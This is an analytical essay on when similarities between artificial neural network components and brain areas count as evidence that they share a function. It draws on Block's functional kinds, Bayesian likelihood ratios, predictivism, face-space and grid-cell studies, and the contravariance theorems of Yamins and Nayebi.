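# Design inspiration and discovered convergence as evidence that AI components and brains do the same job

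## Borrowed names, copied designs and similarities found later

Artificial neural networks are computer systems made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. They underlie most of today's AI, from image recognition to chatbots, and researchers have long compared their parts with parts of brains and minds. Some of these parts have psychological names, such as attention or memory. Others copy a structure that physiologists had already found in an animal. In other cases nobody planned the similarity, and researchers noticed it only when they examined a finished system. These cases differ a good deal as evidence that a part of a machine and a part of a brain do the same job. Evidence that they do the same job does not settle whether the machine also has experiences.

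### What designers fix and what training fixes

The basic unit of a network, the artificial neuron, takes in a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ and multiplies each by a connection strength, or weight. It adds up the results together with a constant b and passes the total through a nonlinear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f outputs zero when the total is negative and the total itself otherwise. Without a nonlinear step like this, any stack of units would reduce to a single weighted sum. The units form layers. The first layer receives the input (such as the pixel values of a picture), later layers process the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer produces the answer.

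A network's designers choose its architecture, meaning how many layers it has and which units connect to which. The architecture doesn't set the weights, which start out random, so *Superposition mechanism as a neural basis for understanding others* describes a new network as having no specific function. The network acquires a function through training, in which a program gives it an example, scores its output against an objective such as naming the object in a picture, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this many times.

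*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* lists three things that designers specify: the architecture, the objective and the rule for updating the weights. *Beyond the reducing valve* counts the training data as a fourth. Designers do not choose the weights. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) wrote that machine learning tends to avoid precisely designed codes and circuits in favour of brute-force optimisation, though they also noted a trend towards building in dedicated systems for attention and memory.

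So people design the features of an architecture, while features that appear only in the trained weights arise under task pressure, the push that training exerts towards whatever solves the problem. Natural selection exerts the same general kind of push on brains. The distinction is imperfect because an architecture can favour some features before training, so careful studies also examine an untrained control with the same architecture and random weights.

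For each input, a layer produces a list of activity values, one per unit, and this pattern is the network's representation of the input. In a brain area, the representation is the pattern of firing across cells. Comparing single units with single neurons is a poor way to look for a match. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) points out that rotating, rescaling or reordering a population's activity can change how each unit behaves without changing the computation the population carries out. Researchers therefore usually use many units at once. One method predicts the activity of a recorded neuron from a weighted mix of a network's units. Another checks whether pairs of pictures that evoke similar patterns in the brain also do so in the network. The degree of match is called alignment, which here is unrelated to AI safety.

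A pattern of activity in a network can closely match one in the brain even if nothing else in the network depends on it. Ablation, in which the experimenter silences or removes a part and observes what stops working, can test for this dependence. In 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the language model Claude, blocked a small set of internal patterns that it calls the J-space. The model still conversed normally but lost what the company describes as its higher-order cognitive functions.

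### Same results, same procedure, same physical parts

A mousetrap or a carburettor is defined by its causal role and can be made of different materials, whereas water is defined by its composition. The philosopher Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, calls kinds like mousetraps functional kinds. The claim that part of a network does the job of part of a brain is likewise about causal role. It means that the two parts take corresponding inputs, transform them in corresponding ways and affect the rest of their systems in corresponding ways. This functional similarity can be stronger or weaker.

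Two pocket calculators that agree on every multiplication may still follow different procedures. Block describes two multiplying machines that both accept and display decimal numbers. One converts the numbers to binary, multiplies in binary and converts back, while the other works in decimal throughout. Their answers are identical, but Block denies that they are computationally equivalent. Another of his multipliers has no multiplication step. To multiply 6 by 7, it starts from zero and adds 6 repeatedly while a counter runs down from 7 to 0.

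Systems that produce identical results can work differently inside. Block imagined a machine that stores a reply, written in advance by its programmers, to everything a person could type in an hour of conversation. It would pass for human for that hour but would have, in his phrase, "the intelligence of a jukebox". *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) reports that Guest and Martin (2023) make the same point in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, using two clocks that look alike from outside, although one is digital inside and the other analogue.

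Response times and errors carry some information about procedure that correct answers alone do not. The calculator that multiplies by repeated addition needs a hundred times as many rounds for 6 × 700 as for 6 × 7, so timing it could reveal its method. Lindsay (2020) observes in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* that there is only one way to classify a picture correctly and many ways to get it wrong, which makes a match in errors more informative than a match in accuracy.

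Requiring the same physical parts as well is much stricter. An AND gate, one of the elementary components of a computer, outputs a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Block describes one built from electrical switches and a magnet, and another built from a leashed cat and three mice. The cat strains hard enough to lift the third mouse's gate, which lets that mouse reach the cheese, only when the other two mice are both in view. The two AND gates do the same job but have no parts in common. A silicon network and a brain are also made of different parts, so the dispute over whether they share a function is mostly about whether they produce the same results and use the same procedure.

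Block's gates also raise the question of how finely to compare two systems. He counts basic processors as equivalent if their inputs and outputs are identical, where a basic processor is one whose inner workings belong to another science, such as electronics. He does not think identical inputs and outputs are enough for anything composed of further processing steps. Neither a cortical area with millions of cells nor a layer of a large network is a basic processor, so anyone who claims that they do the same job has to address the steps between input and output.

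Machine-learning researchers often use "functional" more narrowly. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reserves "functional similarity" for comparisons of networks' outputs and calls comparisons of their inner activity "representational". Lindsay uses a related distinction between functional models, which only match a system's outputs, and mechanistic models, whose components also parallel the system's. In both usages, "functional" refers to outputs alone. A claim that two things do the same job needs the wider sense, which includes the transformation and its effects.

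### Three routes to a resemblance

"Attention" in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a name borrowed from psychology for an operation that weights some pieces of the input more heavily than others. The name is evidence only of what the people who chose it had in mind. It does not rule out a real likeness, and *Brain-AI convergence* argues that attention-based processing is one of several parallels between transformers and the neocortex at the level of the algorithm. That argument has to rest on evidence about the two mechanisms, and it would be just as strong or weak if the operation had been called "weighting".

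The design of an AI component may be copied from the brain. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the Neocognitron, a vision model whose units reproduce the basic features of cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats.

The resemblance may instead be a discovered similarity, which nobody built in. *Alignment between Brains and AI* compared the internal representations of 630 language and vision models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Models that performed better also matched the scans better, with a correlation of 0.89 among language models and 0.53 among vision models. Because the scans recorded responses to pictures, the result for language models reflects a shared organisation of what the pictures mean. It does not directly compare how brains and models process language. The J-space is another example, since Anthropic found it in a model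 that was already trained.

One system can combine borrowed names, copied designs and similarities found later. The Neocognitron's "S-cells" took both their name and their basic behaviour from Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells. Its descendants, the convolutional networks, kept the copied arrangement of local filters followed by pooling. When engineers train these networks on photographs, the first layer learns filters that respond to stripes at particular orientations, much as cells in the primary visual cortex do, without anyone specifying them by hand. Lindsay argues that the features designers put in cannot validate the network as a model of vision, so the support has to come from additional, "non-engineered" matches.

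The question of whether convolutional networks copied the visual cortex or converged on it therefore has to be answered separately for each feature. *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (2020) lists the hierarchy of the visual system, periodic memory consolidation and grid-like codes for navigation together as similarities "discovered to this date", but Fukushima planned the layered hierarchy from the beginning. A forum post, *Theories of Biological Inspiration*, is more careful about causes. It offers four explanations for resemblances between AI techniques and biology: there is only one good answer to find, engineers copy evolution, engineers like machines that resemble themselves, or the likeness is marketing. The post acknowledges that the mixture varies from technique to technique. One reply argues that convolutional networks look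 less biological on closer inspection, because many of their working tricks, such as applying identical weights at every position in the image, came from abstract considerations.

### The claim under test, and the doubts about it

Simony, Grossman and Malach (2024), in *Brain-machine convergent evolution*, argue that parallels between artificial and biological networks are informative precisely because the systems are so different. Their model is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. Rafael Malach, in remarks that Weizmann USA published, compares the case to aeroplanes, whose wings resemble those of insects and birds. The reasoning is that a shared word reflects the designers' vocabulary and a copied structure reflects their reading, while a solution that two systems reach independently reflects the problem. If this is right, independent convergence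 under task pressure is better evidence of shared function than a shared name or a shared origin. (The aeroplane is a less tidy example than it looks, since early designers of wings studied birds.)

Independence is the hard condition to meet, because it requires that the two systems resemble each other only because they solve the same problem, and AI and brain science have long influenced each other. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* traces a line from Alan Turing's theory of computation to the brain theories of Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Donald Hebb, and from there to Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an early neural network. John von Neumann's 1945 design for the digital computer ran to 49 pages and cited one work, a paper on the logic of nervous activity, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive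 rights on how to create intelligence*. But influence on the field as a whole does not account for every feature of every machine, and a theory of neurons that influenced computer design does not explain why a trained network should develop filters for oriented stripes.

Brains and networks can also develop similar features because they see similar natural images and solve similar recognition tasks. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) presents this as a sceptic's objection. It replies that evolution, development and local learning on a tight energy budget are profoundly different from the optimisation of a network with abundant computing power, so a common result points to a common constraint. That reply seems fair, but it doesn't separate the constraints set by the task from those set by the data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) attributes the match between brains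 and models to similar "task and data constraints", and cites work in which training data played a large part. If the data mostly explains the match, a shared feature may reflect the statistics of photographs more than anything the task requires.

A theory can also shape what researchers look for in a model. Anthropic says that a prominent neuroscience theory inspired its J-space experiments, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, confirm that it was their own theory, the global neuronal workspace. Using a theory to guide experiments differs from building it into the model, but it still gave the researchers a template, and people find matches to a template more easily than they find structures nobody has thought of.

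*How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) reports the opposite order of events, with a computing engine designed for speed, power and cost and a resemblance to hippocampal circuits "noticed afterwards". The paper treats this as a stronger claim than mimicry would be. However, the evidence for that history is the designer's own account. The parallel is also loose. The engine and the hippocampus both spread an input over many units, transform it locally and merge the partial results into one reading, a description that fits more systems than a detailed one would.

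Even a similarity that was not copied from the brain may not amount to a shared job, because similar features can serve different functions. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* reports that in linear networks, a simplified kind that mathematicians can analyse fully, similar networks can compute different things and dissimilar ones can compute the same thing. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which models with qualitatively different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations about equally well, so the match cannot show which of them works as the brain does. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* gives an example in which a language model trained to predict the next word yields features that predict brain activity well, and an experimenter concludes that the brain is also predicting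 the next word. That conclusion may be false, since features useful for that task could be useful for many others.

In animals, shared origin is strong evidence that two parts do the same job, which casts doubt on any general ranking that puts convergence on top. Biologists call a similarity homology when two species inherited it from a common ancestor, and analogy when similar functions evolved separately. A physiologist who learns what an area of a macaque's visual cortex does will expect the corresponding human area to do much the same, because both species inherited it. Inheritance can mislead, since a bat's wing and a human hand evolved from the same ancestral forelimb but do very different work. Still, the ranking looks safer if it is confined to machines, because an engineer who copies a brain copies only the few features that somebody has already described, whereas offspring inherit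 all the instructions for growing the organ, including those nobody has understood.

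## Why the history of a similarity changes what it proves

The case for convergence relies on the judgement that two systems that share only a problem are unlikely to arrive at the same feature by chance. The likelihood of such a coincidence depends on where the feature came from.

### The argument from distant systems

Rafael Malach's group at the Weizmann Institute of Science set out the argument in *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups* (Grossman, Gaziv and colleagues, 2019). The group studied epilepsy patients whose surgeons had placed electrodes inside their skulls before an operation. The patients looked at pictures and pressed a button whenever one repeated. Of 8,916 recording sites in 61 patients, 96 sites in 33 patients responded more strongly to faces than to places or patterns.

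The patients saw one or two of three picture sets, each with ten faces. For each of the 45 pairs of faces in a set, the researchers calculated how far apart the brain's responses were. These distances describe what they call a face space, in which faces that evoke similar responses lie close together. They then gave the same pictures to VGG-Face, a convolutional network that recognises faces about as well as people do, and calculated the same distances in each of its layers. The brain's distances correlated with those in the middle layers, but not with those in the early layers, which respond to simple visual features, or the last layers, which represent who the person is. The result held in two of the sets. In the third, which had the fewest recording sites, a similar trend disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of layers they had tried.

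Grossman and colleagues reason that if two very different systems develop similar characteristics while solving a similar task, those characteristics are probably important for the task. They add that the more the two systems differ, the more compelling this inference becomes.

Simony and colleagues later extended the argument from faces to grid cells. These neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, fire whenever an animal stands at one of many places in a repeating triangular pattern. Simony and colleagues model them as doing something like JPEG compression, which describes each small block of a picture as a sum of standard wave patterns and saves space by storing the less noticeable ones coarsely or not at all. The JPEG standard dates from 1992 and neuroscientists discovered grid cells in 2005, so JPEG's designers cannot have copied them. However, the model establishes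 only that grid cells could do this job.

Malach's argument most directly supports the conclusion that a feature matters for a task. Grossman and colleagues also examined the further question of whether a part of the network does the same job as a part of the brain. They gave the network new pictures of the same people with different haircuts or expressions, or with their heads turned. The network's last layer still identified the person 92% of the time, but the two layers that best matched the brain did so only 63% and 66% of the time. Turning the heads to profile eliminated the match with the brain recordings. The researchers concluded that the brain's face areas mostly represent how a picture of a face looks, not whose face it is.

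That conclusion attributes the job of the network's layers to the brain. But only the network was tested on the turned heads, and the researchers acknowledge that the brain's responses might have stayed the same under those changes. If so, the face areas would be doing something the matching layers can't. The similarity gave the researchers a good hypothesis about the face areas, and testing it would require showing patients the altered pictures.

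### How far a similarity should move belief

How much a similarity should change someone's mind depends on two probabilities. One is the probability of observing the similarity if the component and the brain area share a function. The other is the probability of observing it if they don't. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(similarity, if the function is shared) ÷ P(similarity, if it is not)

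The ratio acts on odds, so a starting belief of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then multiplies:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

With a ratio of 8, odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, a probability of 8/17, or about 47%. The figures in the table are illustrative. Nobody has measured such probabilities for a real component.

| Observation | Probability if the function is shared | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards, from 10% |
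|---|---|---|---|---|
| A psychological name, chosen before any test | equal | equal | 1 | 10% |
| A discovered similarity | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 47% |
| The same similarity, where shared influences could have produced it | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Two independent discoveries, each with a ratio of 8 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 64 | 88% |
| Two discoveries, where the second merely repeats the first | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 47% |

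A name that a designer gives a component before testing it is little evidence that the component does the same job as its counterpart in the brain, because the designer would probably have chosen that name either way. A feature copied from the brain is no evidence, because engineers put it there and are certain to find it whether or not the two do the same job.

Copying can still affect the starting probability. If the engineers copied the part of a brain mechanism responsible for its function, 30% might be a fairer starting point than 10%, and a discovered similarity with a ratio of 8 would then raise it to 77%. But the copied structure may also make further similarities more likely regardless of function. If it raises the probability of finding the similarity when the functions differ from 0.1 to 0.5, belief goes from 30% to only 41%, which is below the 47% for a system that copied nothing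 and started at 10%. Copying the right part can therefore raise the starting probability while weakening the evidence from later similarities. Engineers can also copy the wrong thing. One of the replies to *Theories of Biological Inspiration* mentions people who set out to copy biology but had mistaken beliefs about how it worked, and copying of that kind gives little reason to raise the starting probability.

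The network could look equally brain-like in both rows for a single discovered similarity. The rows differ only in what else might have produced the likeness. Malach's point about distance also concerns these other explanations, because the less two systems have in common, the fewer explanations remain apart from the task. But distance doesn't raise the starting probability that the systems share a function, and may well lower it. Someone who gives a machine very unlike the brain a 1% chance of sharing a function with a brain area should raise that to about 7.5% after a finding with a ratio of 8, which is a large change but still leaves the claim improbable.

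The 0.8 is an assumption too. Two parts could do the same job without looking alike, and this is more likely when the task allows many solutions, so the figure should be lower for such tasks. The 0.8 also affects how much a failed search for the similarity should lower our belief in a shared function. If a shared function would produce the similarity 80% of the time and its absence would produce it 10% of the time, a failed search has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 to 0.9, and a starting belief of 10% falls to about 2.4%. Reports that mention only the similarities leave out the evidence from failed searches.

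Ratios multiply only when the findings are independent. Testing the same network on the same brain scans with a second, closely related measure adds almost nothing. Most real pairs of findings fall between these extremes. If one similarity gives another a probability of, say, 0.5 even where no function is shared, the second finding contributes a ratio of 1.6 instead of 8. Together the two raise belief from 10% to about 59%, compared with 88% if they were independent.

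### Prediction, accommodation and use-novelty

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about the closely related question of whether a theory gains more support from a fact it predicted than from one it was built to fit. Predictivism is the view that it does. The early literature distinguished the two kinds of fact by date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a consequence of a theory counted as a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and as an accommodation if somebody had.

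The date a fact was discovered turned out to be a poor criterion for how strongly it supports a theory. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years, and physicists counted it as strong support. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed asking instead whether the scientist had used the fact to construct the theory, and John Worrall developed this idea into what is now called use-novelty. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall denies that whether the theory or the evidence came first affects how strongly the evidence confirms the theory.

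Under the criterion of use-novelty, a similarity between a network and the brain can count as evidence even if the fact about the brain was already known. Hubel and Wiesel described cells tuned to oriented stripes long before anyone trained a convolutional network on photographs, but the similar filters that such networks learn are still use-novel if nobody relied on those cells to set them. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* examined a network trained to classify images and found units, particularly in the middle layers, that preferred object boundaries with particular curvatures. Neurons in V4, a mid-level area of the primate visual cortex, have similar preferences. The boundary tuning is use-novel because the training supplied no information about boundaries, but the network's layered structure is not, because its design followed the visual system.

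Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation Post Hoc Monsters and Novel Predictions*, quotes Worrall on why it matters whether someone used a fact to build a theory. Worrall complains that any core idea can be worked into a system with the right consequences, so having them gives no reason to prefer the idea. Votsis also quotes a shorter version, "Accommodation is easy," from Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober.

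In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober trace the problem with accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already known, to overfitting. A theory overfits when it has so much freedom that it captures the accidents of the data along with the pattern. Comparisons between networks and brains routinely run this risk. Suppose a researcher predicts one neuron's responses to 100 pictures from a weighted mix of 1,000 network units. With ten times as many weights as pictures, some set of weights will almost always reproduce the responses exactly, whatever they were, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that the network resembles the brain. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting. Researchers in this field usually guard against it by fitting the weights on one set of pictures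 and testing them on another.

Deborah Mayo (2014) examines the suspect practice of using data to construct or select a hypothesis that fits, then using the same data "again" as evidence for it. She argues that a good test need not avoid this double use, and that avoiding it does not guarantee a good test. She thinks the important question is how severe the test was, meaning how probable it is that the test would have exposed the hypothesis if it were false.

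She uses forensic work as one example of how double use can be harmless. Investigators might search a database of a million people for the DNA profile left at a crime scene and find one match. If an innocent person has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, the probability of any innocent match in the whole database is about one in a thousand, so the sample can both lead to the suspect and be strong evidence against him. If the chance for each person were one in a thousand, the same search would produce about a thousand innocent matches. A prediction can also be novel without being a severe test. Someone could predict, before looking, that a new vision network will respond to edges, but so many kinds of vision system do this that a correct prediction would be weak evidence that this one works like a brain.

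Mayo does not assign probabilities to hypotheses, so she would not use the 10% starting point. But a severe test in her sense is one that a false hypothesis would probably fail, so the similarity must be unlikely if the component and the brain do not share a function. A copied feature provides no test because it could not have been absent. A feature that emerged in training can provide one, but its severity depends on how easily the feature could have failed to emerge, which varies from case to case.

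According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, the philosopher Peter Achinstein thinks predictivism only seems plausible because of other factors, such as the procedure used to select the evidence. The history of science doesn't settle the matter either. In 1818, Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light led to the surprising prediction that a disc's shadow would have a bright spot in the middle, and an experiment confirmed it. Heather Douglas and P. D. Magnus report in *State of the field* that scholars have repeatedly evaluated cases like this one without agreeing on whether the scientists involved gave the successful prediction special weight.

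Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties*, simulated four earlier experiments on macaque face areas in a variety of convolutional networks. Their test was severe because they required a single layer to reproduce several properties of a given face area at once, which is much harder to do by luck than reproducing one. The higher layers did this reasonably well for the anterior face areas, but no layer in any of the networks did it for the middle face areas. Allowing a different layer for each property could have produced a match for the middle areas too, but that match would have been much weaker evidence.

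### Three conditions inside the word "discovered"

Researchers who call a similarity "discovered" may mean that nobody built the feature in, that the two systems have independent histories, or that the feature would be unlikely unless the systems shared a function. A similarity can meet some of these conditions without meeting them all.

It is not always clear whether a feature counts as built in. *Brain-AI convergence* lists among its parallels learning from prediction errors, attention-based processing, and mixtures of experts, in which a network sends each input to a few of its many specialised subnetworks. People choose all of these when they design a language model. They may still be cases of convergence if engineers settled on them because they worked, without looking to the brain, as the designers of JPEG did. Engineers try things and keep what succeeds, which is also a kind of task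 pressure. So we should ask whether a built-in feature is there because somebody knew that brains have it.

A resemblance to the brain that nobody built into a model may still not have arisen independently, particularly in a language model. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so if their internal patterns resemble those in human brains, they may have picked up part of that organisation from the writers.

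A feature can also be unplanned and independent but so common that finding it means little. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the weights of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and compared how its last convolutional layer responded to faces and to 15 other classes of image. They found face-selective units even though the network had learned nothing. Finding such units in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that it has acquired a mechanism for recognising faces.

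The face-space result of Grossman and colleagues holds up better by this standard. When they gave VGG-Face random weights, its correlation with the brain almost disappeared, so the architecture alone does not explain the match. Matching the pictures for brightness or removing their backgrounds made no significant difference, which is evidence against simple image properties as the cause. But the same architecture trained to classify objects instead of faces produced a similar match. The researchers suggest that the match may depend on general object features rather than anything specific to faces. Their result therefore supports a shared way of encoding what things look like more than a shared mechanism for recognising people.

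Grid cells raise a different difficulty, because several functions could explain the same pattern. In 2018 researchers trained a network to find its way through a virtual environment, and it developed activity resembling that of grid cells. Such networks learn path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Diana Kwon's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain* quotes Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering grid cells, as saying the 2018 paper "came out of the blue, like a shot".

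*Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing* (2025) accepts path integration as an important driving force but derives the pattern differently. Its mathematical argument starts from a code in which sequences of cells represent trajectories through two-dimensional space. The most efficient solution needs only seven cells and produces a hexagonal layout. Simony and colleagues offer compression as a further explanation. If all these accounts lead to the same pattern, observing it can't favour one over the others, although it may favour all of them over accounts based on jobs that would not produce it.

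Only one of the three conditions, that the feature be improbable without a shared function, enters the likelihood ratio directly. The other two matter because a built-in feature or a common influence makes the similarity more probable when the systems share no function.

### How independence fails

In *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?*, the philosopher Lotem Elber-Dorozko argues that because the task is the only constraint on trained networks, it is a worthwhile scientific finding when their workings correlate with neural activity. In practice, a network usually has other constraints.

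One source of similarity is a copied architecture. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* credits psychologists and computer scientists jointly with developing both convolutional networks and backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each weight. Ricard Solé and Luís Seoane argue in *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (2022) that important similarities between brains and computers have come from both convergent evolution and inspiration. A good score for a whole system therefore doesn't show which similarities its designers built in.

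Such a score can also hide large differences. MouseNet's designers modelled the network directly on the anatomy of the mouse brain and reported that its activity closely matched that of neurons in the mouse cortex. *Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy* arranged the units of each system by how they respond to stimuli. The neurons of the primary visual cortex formed a nearly continuous spread, while MouseNet's units fell into clusters. Units in a cluster typically came from the same feature map, a group of units that apply one filter at different positions in the image. In this case, the network's population was organised differently from the brain's despite the copied anatomy and the high similarity score.

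Human-made data can connect two systems whose designs have nothing in common. *Alignment between Brains and AI* found closer matches to brain scans in better-performing models, and its 2025 preprint concluded that optimisation for a task "naturally drives" systems towards brain-like strategies. According to Shen, Zhao and colleagues in *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, the sample included 36 language models, 594 vision models, and scans of four people viewing natural images that came with matched captions. People write captions, and people wrote most of the text from which language models learn. A model that is better at language may match the brain better because it has learned more precisely how people group and describe things. That would be interesting, but the model would not have arrived at the brain's solution independently. This is less of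 a problem for the vision models, though they learned from photographs taken by people, who usually chose what to put in the frame.

Researchers can also undermine independence by selecting models for their likeness to the brain. Suppose a laboratory trains a hundred networks, compares each with the same brain recordings and keeps the best match. The recordings then influence which network the laboratory reports, just as they would influence the design if an engineer copied from them. Testing the network on new recordings would show whether the match was partly luck. But even if the match held up, it would not show that the task alone produced it, because the laboratory chose the network for its resemblance.

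Fitting networks' features to brain data can also make it harder to tell which network best resembles the brain. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compared several networks with a high-level area of the human visual cortex under different combinations of training and fitting, and tested the results on independent data. After training and fitting, all the networks predicted the area well. Testing on independent data guards against overfitting, but a match that every network achieves can't single out one of them.

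Searching until a likeness turns up is the most common of these failures and perhaps the hardest for outsiders to see. Suppose researchers compare one brain area with 20 parts of a network, each of which does a different job but has a 10% chance of looking similar. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one apparent match is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Even if a true counterpart would be certain to produce a match, the likelihood ratio is then only about 1.1, so a match raises the probability that the network contains a true counterpart from 10% to about 11%. Neighbouring layers of a real network resemble each other, which makes the problem smaller than in this example, but researchers also choose among measures, brain areas, stimuli and training settings. Work on grid cells has had this problem. *Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing* notes that whether grid-like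 units appear in trained networks often depends on specific choices of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training.

A study's size does not reliably show how much its conclusion depends on searching for matches. The comparison of 630 models produced over 60 million measurements of alignment, many of which could be high by chance, but its main result is a trend across all the models and does not depend on picking the best match. Grossman and colleagues' study was far smaller, but they still had to correct for the number of layers they examined because they were looking for the layers that matched. Such corrections work only when researchers count every comparison they made, including those they abandoned early.

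Independence is also of little use if the two systems faced different problems. Elber-Dorozko argues that anyone who models a cognitive capacity has to consider its etiology, or how it came about. Researchers often train vision networks to sort photographs into categories people have chosen, whereas the visual cortex evolved in animals that needed to find food, avoid predators and move around without falling. Naming objects came very late in that history. A similarity between the two might then reflect some need that both tasks share, and researchers would have to identify that need before they could say what job the two parts have in common.

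## Whether a hard task leaves only a few solutions

Two systems can solve the same problem by different procedures, as Block's multiplying machines do. The fact that both succeed is therefore stronger evidence that they use the same procedure when fewer procedures would work. If only one would work, any system that solved the problem would have to use it. With hundreds to choose from, we wouldn't expect two successful systems to match closely, and a shared design or shared training data would explain a match better than the problem itself. Theorists have tried to work out which case real tasks are closer to.

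### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, proposed that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has and the more those solutions resemble one another. They call this the contravariance principle. It applies to networks of a fixed size, because a network of unlimited size could store an answer for every case.

A network that only has to tell daytime photographs from night-time ones could add up pixel brightness, check the top of the picture for blue, or look for street lamps. A network that has to name a thousand kinds of object, from any angle and in any light, can't rely on such shortcuts. Each added requirement rules out some procedures that met the earlier ones.

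Neuroscientists often simplify a task until they can control every part of it, but this also makes it easier for a model to solve the task in a way the brain does not. If hard tasks leave only a few solutions, a model that solves a hard, natural task is more likely to have found the brain's solution.

Cao and Yamins argued for all this without mathematically defining difficulty or the number of solutions. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give one set of definitions and prove theorems from them.

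### From matching layers to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi compare two networks, A and B, on the same inputs, using each unit's weighted sum before the nonlinear step. For a layer of d units, these sums form a list z = (z₁, …, z_d).

Two layers are weakly aligned if an affine map, meaning a matrix T plus a constant list a, turns one network's sums into the other's for every input x:

z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a

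The map must also keep distinct patterns distinct. Under weak alignment, a unit in B may be a mixture of all the units in A. Researchers use the same kind of map when they predict a neuron's activity from a weighted mix of a network's units. Strong alignment requires each unit in A to have its own counterpart in B, with the same activity apart from a change of scale, though the units may come in a different order.

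Because of the nonlinear step, strong alignment is much closer to weak alignment than it looks. The common function that replaces negative sums with zero has a bend at zero. Suppose A has two units with sums z₁ and z₂, while B's two units compute z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The layers are weakly aligned, since B's sums are mixtures of A's. After the nonlinear step, however, A's activity bends where z₁ or z₂ equals zero, and B's bends where z₁ equals z₂ or −z₂. These bends carry over to the next layer, and no affine map can move or remove them, so the two networks can't also be weakly aligned there. Networks that are weakly aligned at both layers must therefore bend in the same places, which requires their units to match one to one.

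This argument applies only to units whose bends make a difference. If a unit's sum stays positive for every input in the task, its bend never shows, and if the next layer ignores a unit, it has no effect at all. Yamins and Nayebi call a unit used if the task's inputs push its sum across zero and the next layer takes up its output. They then measure the difficulty of a task for a given layer as m, the smallest number of used units with which any network of the same general architecture can bring its error below a chosen level. If A and B are weakly aligned at this layer and the next, and A reaches that level of error, then

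share of A's units matched one to one in B ≥ m ÷ d

where d is the number of units in A's layer. A task that forces the layer to use 80 units, in a layer of 100, guarantees that at least 80% of A's units have their own counterparts in B. The other 20 may or may not have them. If A's layer had 400 units and the task still required 80, the guarantee would fall to 20%. An easy task that required 5 units in a layer of 100 would guarantee only 5%. These are minimum figures, and two networks could match much better than the theorem requires.

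No two real networks are exactly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. It subtracts a penalty from the guarantee, and the penalty grows with the square of the mismatch at the two layers. The penalty also depends on a constant that they have not calculated for any standard architecture, so the theorem does not yet give a number that experimenters could check.

### Zippering

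The first theorem assumes that two neighbouring layers are already weakly aligned, and doesn't explain why separately trained networks should reach that state. In 2025, Imran Thobani and colleagues described a pattern that suggested an explanation. They trained several copies of an image-recognition network similar to AlexNet, each from different random weights. Within each layer, the copies came close to weak alignment before the nonlinear step and moved apart after it, and then the weighted sums of the next layer brought them back together. The researchers called this alternation zippering.

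In a related result, Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer and every layer is minimal, then the networks match unit by unit at every earlier layer too. Minimal roughly means that no unit duplicates work that other units already do. If the networks disagreed at an early layer, the nonlinear steps that follow would amplify the disagreement until the last layers disagreed as well.

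A possible counterexample is a null network, a run of layers that each change the activity but together leave it as it was. If two copies of a network had a null network inserted, one near the beginning and the other near the end, they would give identical answers with quite different layers in between. Yamins and Nayebi show that minimality rules out most null networks. The rest require such special combinations of weights that a random choice would practically never produce one.

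In the approximate version, the guarantee weakens with distance from the output. Let e be the mismatch at the last layer, L the most that a mismatch can grow in one step backwards, and θ the accuracy (at most 1) that a match between two units must reach. If L is the same at every step, then k steps back from the last layer

share of matched units ≥ 1 − e²L²ᵏ ÷ ((1 − θ)²d)

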